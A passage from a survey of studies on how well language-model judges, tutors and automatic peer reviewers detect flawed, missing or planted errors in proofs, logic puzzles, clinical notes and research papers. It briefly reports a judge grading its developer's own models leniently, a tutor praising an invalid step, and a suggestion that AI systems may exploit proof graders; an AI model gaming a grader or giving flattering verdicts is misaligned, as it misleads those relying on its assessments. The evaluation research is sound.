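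All three judges date from 2025, so the figures for altered steps may well understate what current models can do. There is less reason to expect this for deleted steps, because all nine of Sun and colleagues' judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, did poorly on missing steps.

### A rule that the proof never cites

Logic puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can check whether a step follows from exactly the premises it cites. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, built 900 puzzles, each with a list of facts and rules in English and a conclusion to prove. Models had to find as many proofs as they could and list the facts and rules used at each step. One proof, by the model QwQ-32B, contains a step that amounts to this:

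> Operational (from the previous step).
> Dispensers (a given fact).
> So: controlled.

The two cited premises could both be true while "controlled" is false. They lead to the conclusion through Rule 5 of the puzzle, under which "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". Another model's proof of the same conclusion cited Rule 5, but QwQ-32B's didn't. Wu and colleagues translated each step into formal logic and had Prover9, a theorem-proving program, check it using only the premises it cited. Prover9 rejected this step, while the language-model judges accepted it.

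Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that judges fill gaps in proofs. The verdicts are consistent with that, but a judge that failed to detect the missing rule would also have accepted the step. The flaw is also milder than a truly missing premise, because the puzzle supplies Rule 5 and the proof only fails to cite it, which a lenient marker might treat as a careless reference. Accepting the step was still a mistake, because the instructions required every step to list what it used.

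The judges are sometimes too strict as well. In another proof from the same puzzle, one step is that there is no infection, because one of two conditions holds and each rules out infection. Prover9 confirmed that this step is valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected it, perhaps because it combines several inferences.

Wu and colleagues don't report how often judges accept steps with an uncited rule across the dataset. The nearest figures are for agreement with human annotators, who were four of the paper's co-authors:

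| Evaluator | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Translation plus Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The disagreements include both flawed steps that a judge accepted and sound steps that it rejected. Gap-filling can therefore explain wrong verdicts on at most about 14% of all the steps that Gemini 3 Pro judged, and at most 23% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A judge could still have accepted a large share of the flawed steps. If a fifth of the steps were flawed and all of Gemini's disagreements were wrong acceptances, it would have accepted about 70% of the flawed steps. Without a count of flawed steps, nobody can tell whether the true share is near 70% or near zero.

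### Wrong steps and unexpected ones

*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026), also in elementary logic, tested seven models as tutors on 516 half-finished proofs from the logs of a university course. The course allows 15 rules of inference, so a program can list every valid way to continue each proof. The correct answers are therefore known without anyone having to plant an error.

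Each model played a student and wrote the next step, naming the rule and the earlier lines it relied on. The same model then played a tutor and labelled the step as optimal, valid but roundabout, or incorrect. It did this in three conditions, which differed in how much of an expert's solution it saw and whether it also saw another tutor's feedback. The models gave 10,836 verdicts in all.

The tutor models recognised optimal steps almost perfectly, but they were always given the expert's next step, so comparing the two would usually have been enough. When the student's step differed from the expert's, the models had to work out whether it was valid, and they did this poorly. Here the detection rate is the share of incorrect steps that a model did not accept as valid, and the false-positive rate covers only valid steps that differed from the expert's.

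| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4% | 38.6% | 33 points |
| o3 | 70.0% | 40.5% | 30 points |
| Mistral Large | 45.6% | 26.3% | 19 points |
| Qwen-3-32B | 71.7% | 54.7% | 17 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.5% | 12.8% | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.4% | 17.1% | 14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2 points |

Llama 3.3 had the highest detection rate, but it is close to useless as a judge because it rejected nearly every step other than the expert's. Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 accepted most steps. Showing the judges the expert's full derivation, rather than only its next line, made little difference overall, though Qwen and Mistral became worse at recognising valid but roundabout steps. The expert's step seems to work much like the final answer to a maths problem. A judge can use it to confirm a match,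 but a judge that relies on it has little basis for assessing reasoning that takes another route.

In one step, a student applied "double negation" to the premise ¬(¬G ∧ B), which rules out G being false while B is true, and concluded that G and B are both true. This doesn't follow, since the premise also holds when both are false. A tutor given only the expert's next line replied, "Great job applying double negation here!" Another tutor, given the full expert solution and this feedback, called the step a good attempt and suggested using a different rule first.

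The exact rates should be treated with some caution. The models were old by 2026, and each one assessed steps that it had written itself, which probably made the errors harder for it to detect. Each model therefore also faced a different set of errors, so the ranking is only rough. Yasir and colleagues also counted a step as incorrect if it reached a valid line but cited the wrong rule or the wrong earlier lines. Some of the steps that the tutors wrongly passed therefore had true conclusions but incorrect citations, much as with the uncited rule in *LogicGraph*.

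### Facts missing from clinical notes

Few studies test the same judges on both missing and false content in the same texts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this with clinical notes. Doctors increasingly use AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and a judge then compares the note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether such judges notice when a note leaves out a fact such as a drug allergy. A note with an omission need not contain any bad inference, so the study bears on reasoning only indirectly.

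The main test used 293 notes with a fact removed and 202 with false content introduced by an addition or alteration, each paired with a clean version of the same note. Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, varying whether it checked accuracy alone or completeness too, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 0.50. The eight versions' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for false content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts.

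The version that scored exactly 0.50 was told to check only that the transcript supported the note. Its failure to detect omissions is understandable, since a note that leaves out an allergy may be accurate in everything it does include. But the four versions explicitly told to look for missing information did little better, scoring 0.54 to 0.63.

These figures also overstate the judges' ability, because in practice nobody has a clean version to compare with. On single notes, the prompt version with the best paired result flagged 8.3% of those with a missing fact and 6.5% of the clean ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than any of the judges in *C2-Faith*, did better with another version of the prompt. It flagged 90.9% of the notes with false content, 19.9% of those with a missing fact and 2.1% of the clean ones. Its net discrimination was 89 points for false content and 18 for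 missing facts.

Fox and colleagues also checked more carefully than most that the missing facts were really missing. In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Mittal and Arike made no comparable check on their deleted steps, and mathematical solutions also contain repetition, so some of the high completeness scores in *C2-Faith* were probably deserved. But redundancy can't explain everything, because when a fact was completely gone from the clinical note, the best version of the judge still scored only 0.69, against 0.94 for false content.

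Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they recommend their own method, though they have released their prompts and nearly all of their data. Most of their judges also ran without extended reasoning. A single planted omission may also be unusually hard to detect, since real notes often lack several facts at once, which gives a judge more chances to notice one. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the judge that had scored 8.3% and 6.5% flagged 29.9% of the notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of the rest.

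### Whether absent content is harder to find than wrong content

In documents, missing lines are fairly clearly harder for models to detect than inserted ones. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes next to a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best of the 14 models averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that penalises both overlooked lines and wrongly listed ones. The three models tested on finding inserted lines instead scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

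Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is how transformers, the kind of network behind these models, process text. A transformer draws information from particular positions in the text, and a deleted line leaves no position to draw from. Putting a marker wherever a line had been deleted improved the scores considerably. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows where to look and would help a human reader for the same reason.

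The clinical study suggests something similar. Giving a judge a list of the facts that a note should contain raised its paired result only from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on whether each fact was present raised it to 0.79. So the judges could often tell that a fact was missing when asked about it specifically. People may not find omissions harder to catch than errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors.

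The evidence for arguments is thinner. *C2-Faith* includes both kinds of flaw, but the judges gave a verdict on altered steps and a score for deleted ones, so the results aren't directly comparable. If a completeness score below 3 counts as a flag, o4-mini flagged 43% of the solutions missing 70% of their middle steps and 9% of those missing 10%. It flagged 94% of the solutions with one altered step. This is the same pattern as in the documents, but the size of the difference is unknown. All the solutions in the completeness task had steps missing, so it has no false-positive rate to subtract. The false-positive rate for altered steps was 40%.

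Gaps in arguments are also likely to be easier to find than gaps in documents, because a reader can work out from the conclusion what the argument needs. A clinical note without the allergy looks normal, and the judge has to go back to the transcript to discover the omission. But a reader who sees "so: controlled" can ask what supports that conclusion. That may be why judges in Sun and colleagues' test caught more missing premises, which left numbers without a source, than missing steps, although the impossible questions may also have revealed the flaw. This only helps a judge that checks what each step depends on, and the judges that accepted the step without Rule 5 apparently didn't check.

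Judges sometimes miss wrong content too. The judges in *C2-Faith* missed between 5% and 17% of altered steps when they looked at one step at a time. As logic tutors, GPT-4.1 and o3 accepted about 30% of incorrect steps, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71%. A language model had written the altered steps in *C2-Faith* to break a sound solution, whereas the tutors were assessing their own mistakes.

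## Research papers with planted faults

Checking the reasoning in a research paper can mean connecting passages that are far apart, such as a claim in the abstract and the number it depends on in a table ten pages later. A reviewer also has to comment on novelty, clarity and related work. An automatic reviewer, a system that uses a language model to read a paper and write a full review, could therefore miss a fault that the same model would catch in a short solution, or notice the fault and leave it out of the review.

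Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether faulty reasoning in a paper changes the reviews that automatic reviewers write. They found no significant effect in any of the 12 systems they tried.

### Breaking the link between evidence and claim

Their model of a paper has four layers. A method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the paper's contribution to knowledge. A conclusion is sound only if its results are sound and together support it, and a finding depends on its conclusions in the same way. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can check mostly from the paper itself whether the results support the conclusions and the conclusions support the findings.

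Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o-mini map these layers in papers that AI and language-processing conferences had accepted. The model then broke one link at a time and adjusted related passages so that the text still read well. These are examples of the three kinds of edit:

| Layer edited | Original | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | A speech model outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech models. | It outperforms all existing models. |
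| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy on a maths test by 5%. | It raises accuracy by 5%, and by 7% in a further case. |
| Result | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907. | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.807. |

The altered finding covers models that were not compared. Other edits to findings presented a correlation as a cause, swapped cause and effect, or dropped a condition. The altered conclusion lacks a premise, because no experiment in the paper shows a 7% improvement. The altered result weakens the support for a conclusion based on the original number.

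Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged that about 90% damaged the paper's soundness. They often disagreed about individual cases, with an agreement score of only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some edits were as small as inserting the word "significant", which a busy human reviewer might well let pass.

The final set has 133 papers, with 391 damaged versions and 540 harmlessly edited ones. The harmless edits switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions to the end. They serve as a control because almost any change to a model's input can change its output. A damaged paper must change the review more than a harmless edit does before the change can be attributed to the faulty reasoning.

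### Twelve systems and no significant effect

Nine of the 12 systems used general models prompted to write a review. The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models, and most were tested both with and without the conference's reviewing guidelines. The other three systems were TreeReviewer, which divides the work among several model calls, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which were trained on peer reviews.

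For each altered paper, Dycke and Gurevych compared the new review with the same system's review of the original. They measured the change in the number of comments about soundness, in the share of positive statements and in the overall score. To rank the systems they used

z = |average change after damage − average change after harmless edits| ÷ standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits

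and averaged z over the three measures. A z of 1 would mean that damage shifted the reviews by as much as they typically vary for no good reason. The 12 systems scored between 0.018 and 0.126. None showed a statistically significant effect on any measure after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, 2 of the 36 comparisons fell below the usual 5% threshold, which is about what chance would produce.

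To check that their method could detect a good reviewer, they simulated one. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, added a comment describing the planted fault and lowered the score. It reached a z of 1.70, with significant effects on all three measures.

### What an average can hide

The simulated reviewer is an easy test of the method because it caught every fault and otherwise repeated itself. Real systems' reviews of an original paper and a harmlessly edited version had much less in common. The overlap in their claims was only 0.27 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical content, compared with 0.96 for the simulated reviewer. That much random variation can easily hide a modest effect.

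Suppose a system's count of soundness comments has a standard deviation of 3, and the system adds one comment about the planted fault in 20% of the damaged papers. Its average rises by 0.2 comments, or 0.07 standard deviations. With 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions, a difference must reach roughly 0.13 standard deviations to be significant (treating the versions as independent, which isn't quite right). This system would therefore usually show no significant effect, even though it catches 20% of the faults. A system that caught 80% would raise its average by 0.27 standard deviations, which would very probably be significant. The null result is good evidence that these systems don't reliably report broken reasoning, but poor evidence that they never do.

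Dycke and Gurevych chose the average partly to address another objection, that a review can't mention every concern. If a paper has little novelty, a reviewer may reasonably write about that and skip a doubtful inference. They answer that damaged papers should still attract more criticism on average, even if some reviews omit the fault. This is persuasive for serious faults, but less so for a single unsupported sentence about a 7% improvement, which could rank below four other weaknesses in nearly every review and might not lower the paper's score.

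The paper also argues that a system unaffected by these planted faults will fail on real papers. That claim is too strong, because a real paper may contain a much larger error, which the system might still detect.

### Whether the review mentions the fault

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 of the same papers but checked directly whether each review listed the planted fault among the paper's weaknesses. GPT-5.4 nano judged whether it did, and only its high-confidence matches counted.

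| System | Model | Finding | Conclusion | Result | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 24% | 27% | 29% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 26% | 20% | 19% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained | 3% | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

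Several of these systems catch some faults, which an average would hide. Dycke and Gurevych tested TreeReview under the name TreeReviewer, but they ran it on GPT-4o-mini. The true rates are probably a little lower than those in the table, because a human check found that about 12% of the matches were wrong. Some reviews got credit for a generic request to discuss how far the results generalise. Fang and colleagues give no rate for the undamaged papers, so nobody knows how often a review would have made a similar complaint without the planted fault.

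ProReviewer keeps a log of the paper's claims and marks each one as supported, weak or invalid, so the log can show whether it noticed a fault that its review left out. Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed faults of each kind. Of the altered conclusions that the review missed, 44% had an inconsistency recorded in the log. In one case, ProReviewer marked a claim as weak because it overstated the results, but the review mentioned only missing baselines and too few tests of individual components. If the sample is typical, ProReviewer noted about 59% of the altered conclusions and reported 27%.

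In these cases the system found the gap but ranked it below other complaints, which is different from silently repairing the gap or overlooking it. This supports the objection that reviews weigh other matters, at least for conclusions. In about half the misses on altered results, however, the system never checked the changed value against the table or figure, and its log marked the text's claim of an improvement as supported.

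### When the model is told to look for errors

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors, each of which undermined a central claim of a machine-learning paper. They asked five models only for errors, so other kinds of comments did not take up space in the answers. Each model could return up to ten passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 included the planted error among its ten passages in 39.1% of papers and among its first three in 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, including the error among its ten passages in 19.8% of papers.

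These errors were unusually hard because Xi and colleagues discarded any that the model planting them judged too easy or could find again in the finished paper. Only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote survived these filters, so the results don't indicate how often a model would catch a typical error. The test also has no papers without planted errors, and a model that always names ten passages will name many sound ones.

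In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) got much higher detection rates from systems that write full reviews. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers and recorded how many links separated each one from a main claim. Their system wrote four reviews per paper, to match two competitors that combine three or four. A contradiction counted as caught if any of the reviews reported it. Their system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of its nearest competitor. Its detection rate fell for contradictions further from the main claims, which suggests that such systems do respond to how much a fault matters.

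Part of the lead came from the underlying model, because their system used Claude Sonnet 4 and the competitors used versions of GPT. Giving one competitor the same Claude model improved it considerably. Some contradictions may also have been easy to spot because they didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, a problem human raters found in 34% of a sample of 50.

### Papers that their authors withdrew

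Withdrawn papers can be used to test models on errors that nobody planted. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started from 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server because of critical errors. Many authors had explained the withdrawal with little more than "some mistakes". The researchers used a language model to narrow the set to 2,190 cases with clearer explanations, then removed errors that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code.

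On papers from this collection, the system that had caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims identified the author's stated error in only 16% of cases. It reached 26% under a looser standard that accepted a similar problem. The other systems scored between 2% and 9% on the strict standard and between 5% and 18% on the looser one.

Some of the drop comes from the strict scoring, which didn't count a match when one author blamed "a flaw in Lemma 9" and the review said that the correctness of Lemma 9 was "not convincingly established". Also, most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were built to review machine learning. But even the looser figure is low enough that success on planted contradictions is a poor guide to success on real errors. Teo and colleagues think the planted contradictions are probably easier to detect.

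Earlier work reported that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of errors in such papers. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that many of those errors tested memory more than reasoning, since a model that has seen a standard formula thousands of times can recognise a wrong version without following the paper's argument. Models get little help from memory of the retractions themselves. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, and each model labelled more than 80% of them as not retracted.

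### Current models

Dycke and Gurevych ran their tests in mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues", and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy of a paper contained up to four errors. The researchers gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions on what to check.

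| Model | Short prompt, astrophysics | Short prompt, machine learning | Long prompt, astrophysics | Long prompt, machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 63.9% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 11.1% | 37.3% | 51.1% |

The short prompt matches the earlier experiments more closely and never mentions errors, yet GPT-5.5 reported more than 60% of the planted errors when given it. With a reviewer this good, the average review would probably change, so the null result from 2025 should not be extended to the best current models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only about one planted error in nine with the same prompt, so even a recent model does not necessarily check the reasoning.

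Many of these errors, such as swapped digits, typos and misquoted sources, are not faults of reasoning in Dycke and Gurevych's sense. The nearest equivalents are among the general issues, where a blatant error is a contradiction between the abstract and the body, and a clear one may be a reference to evidence that doesn't exist. GPT-5.5 caught 67% to 69% of general issues with the short prompt, though the subtle errors in that category were typos. On the original damaged papers, the best result for a large 2026 model is 21%, by AI-Scientist-v2 with Qwen3.5-397B. The gap between 21% and more than 60% could be due to the models, the kinds of fault or the stricter scoring, and nobody has run GPT-5.5 on both sets to find out.

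The citation results support the suspicion about memory. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of citation errors in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about undamaged papers were clearly false, although one model's share reached 22.7% on machine-learning papers with the long prompt. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of sound items, so subtracting them from the detection rates doesn't give net discrimination.

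### How many planted errors human reviewers find

Medical journals have run similar experiments on human reviewers, whom Dycke and Gurevych did not test. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent an emergency-medicine journal's reviewers a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial. The 203 who returned reviews found about a third of the major errors. Sixty-eight per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, the kind of fault Dycke and Gurevych planted.

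*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each of three papers contained nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review. The trial tested whether training helps, and a later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

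So a detection rate of 27% for an automatic reviewer is not obviously worse than that of a journal's volunteer reviewers, and GPT-5.5's rate is about twice theirs. The comparison is loose, because the papers, errors and scoring all differ. People reading a paper with 14 errors may also stop listing them once they have enough to reject it, but that can't explain all the misses. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors. Those who recommended acceptance had no such reason to stop, but they found only 17%.

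## Naturally occurring errors in solutions and proofs marked by experts

To test judges on naturally occurring errors, researchers collect models' real attempts at problems and ask experts to mark them. Experimenters choose the errors they plant, and these tend to be ones that can be described in an instruction, such as a changed number or a deleted step. Models may make other kinds of errors on hard problems.

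### Planted errors and real ones

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) prefer real errors because injected ones may not resemble the mistakes models make, and because people and models write differently. An injected error can also clash with the steps around it. In *C2-Faith*, the steps after the altered one stayed the same, so a judge could notice that they no longer fitted. When a model makes its own mistake, it often builds the next steps on it, so the solution still reads smoothly. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training models on injected errors did not get them to correct themselves, which is some evidence that the difference between injected and real errors matters.

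Real errors take a long time to collect, though. Annotating 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses planted errors instead, partly to save time and partly because controlling the kind and severity of each error makes it easier to learn which mistakes judges miss.

Results on real errors also depend on where the errors came from. Pandit and colleagues found that judges caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a collection of weak models' errors can make judges look better than they would on solutions from today's models. If the experts overlook an error, a judge that catches it is counted as raising a false alarm.

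### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether language models could find mistakes and whether they could fix them. The models generally struggled to find mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. But their performance improved across five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where the mistake was.

*ProcessBench* (2024) established a standard test for locating errors. It contains 3,400 maths solutions written by language models, and a judge must identify the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to primary-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, which Sun and colleagues had to construct, are therefore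 common when the problems are hard.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating errors even when they were given the reference solution.

By late 2025, a judge could score well on *ProcessBench* and still do poorly on harder problems. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 0. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 out of 100 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, which uses problems from recent olympiads. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 judges on *Hard2Verify*, with 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when it judged every step and the researchers used the first step it rejected as its answer.

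### Medicine, law and an invented language

Most of these collections are mathematical. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets that also cover medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. In three of them, versions of GPT-4 inserted the errors, and people or test programs checked them. The other two contain mistakes that models made without being told to.

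One of these two datasets has 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question and criticised GPT-4's reasoning, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The results exclude the 97 questions for which neither clinician chose the official answer.

The other, called CELS, has 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban grammar. The models had to defend both answers to each question, so half of the arguments support the wrong one. Three lawyers reviewed every sentence of the law arguments, and two specialists reviewed every sentence of the others. A sentence counts as flawed if at least two reviewers objected to it, and as ambiguous if only one did. Judges don't have to assess ambiguous sentences.

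Recchia and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. On the medical questions, almost all of them did better than a second clinician, but that clinician did poorly, flagging 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the sound ones, and naming the same error as the first clinician in only 34% of the flawed answers. On Lojban, an expert named the error in 87% of flawed sentences, and every model did much worse, perhaps because there is little Lojban text to learn from.

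A judge's verdicts did not reliably show whether it had identified the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying what was wrong.

The programming data include explanations that reach the right verdict on code through faulty reasoning. Models and human programmers often missed the error. The programmers' description of the error matched the reference description in 26% of these cases, compared with 60% in the wider set. This is consistent with answer confirmation bias in people as well as models, but the low agreement may also mean that some of these explanations have no single obvious flaw.

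### A proof that skips a case

A proof problem often states the conclusion to be proved, so a judge can't learn much by checking the answer. It often has to notice that the author skipped a justification.

One problem from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers, and the hard part is proving that every other number fails. Claude Sonnet 4 split α into a whole number m and a fraction β, then argued from the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3.

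The expert marked this step wrong because it ignores the case where m is even and β is below 1/3, such as β = 0.2. The expert also objected that the proof used a theorem about how multiples of α spread out without giving the estimate it needed or saying which n to choose. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the judge, approved the step.

The number 0.2 does fail the condition, since its first five terms are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their sum isn't a multiple of 5. The flawed step therefore reaches a true conclusion, and comparing that conclusion with the known answer wouldn't reveal the flaw. The approval alone doesn't show whether Seed-OSS-36B filled in the missing case without saying so or failed to detect the gap. In another proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for one input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. Seed-OSS-36B approved that proof too, without mentioning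 the unjustified step.

*Hard2Verify* contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions, and experts marked each step right or wrong. They were strict. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, and so did one that relied on a claim the author hadn't justified. Pandit and colleagues publish two averages of each judge's accuracy on sound and flawed solutions, and these rates for whole solutions follow from them:

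| Judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net discrimination | Named the first wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 14.3% | 79 points | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 19.0% | 71 points | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.7% | 11.9% | 68 points | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 2.4% | 56 points | 24.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 47.5% | 2.4% | 45 points | 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 2.4% | 18 points | 6.3% |

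The weaker judges fail by approving nearly everything. GPT-5 detects flaws well, but it didn't identify the first wrong step in more than a quarter of the flawed solutions it flagged. The false-positive rates are rough because, judging from the figures, only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely sound.

### Marks out of seven

Olympiad graders usually give each proof a mark from 0 to 7, so they must decide how much a gap matters. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had 11 models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each, and two experts marked each of the 264 attempts. The models commonly skipped justification. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, often called an essential step "trivial".

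Petrov and colleagues then had three models act as judges, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. The experts gave an average of 4.6 marks out of 42 for the six problems, while o4-mini gave 9.4, Claude 3.7 gave 17.5 and o3-mini gave 18.7. The judges often gave marks for unjustified reasoning. Although o4-mini came closest to the experts' average, it marked some of OpenAI's other models especially leniently, giving o1-pro 12.8 marks where the experts gave 1.2.

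*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports two results that seem contradictory. Its IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 solutions that experts marked from 0 to 7, which the researchers grouped into four grades with roughly equal numbers of solutions. Given only the problem and the solution, the best judge, o3, chose the experts' grade 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Yet a grader the researchers built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 with the experts on two related sets of problems.

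This grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines, which helped. The correlations also compare each model's average mark over 30 problems, so mistakes on individual proofs partly cancel out. A grader like this can rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) adds that the grader can be less accurate on proofs by AI systems, and suggests treating disagreements with experts as a possible sign that a system is exploiting the grader.

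The grader tended to give too many marks, but it sometimes gave too few. One proof it passed had established that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concluded that B ≥ C. This doesn't follow, because when A = 10, B = 3 and C = 7, the first two inequalities hold but the third is false.

In another case the grader was too harsh. A model had found an unexpected proof that relied on a lemma about a line segment, but the lemma was false as stated because it left out the condition that the segment has a fixed slope. The expert saw that adding the condition repaired the lemma and gave the proof 6 out of 7, while the grader marked the whole solution wrong. The expert was right to repair the lemma because they also reported the gap and deducted a mark for it.

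Ospanov and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, using 48 solutions to the 2025 USA problems. People had planted errors in these solutions. The study measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance, and that penalises large differences most. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With the usual ways of prompting, none of the 14 models reached 0.70, even when given a marking scheme and a reference solution. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. Of the four models whose bias is reported in detail, three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

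### University-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test on real errors, with 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

One proof concludes that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The expert called this gap fatal and also noted a harmless sign error. The missing premise is true, and a knowledgeable reader could easily supply it, but the argument fails without it. Similar reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, since every whole number above 1 has a larger square and so can't be the largest.

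The judges had to decide whether each proof was correct:

| Judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 52 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 17.5% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 49 points |
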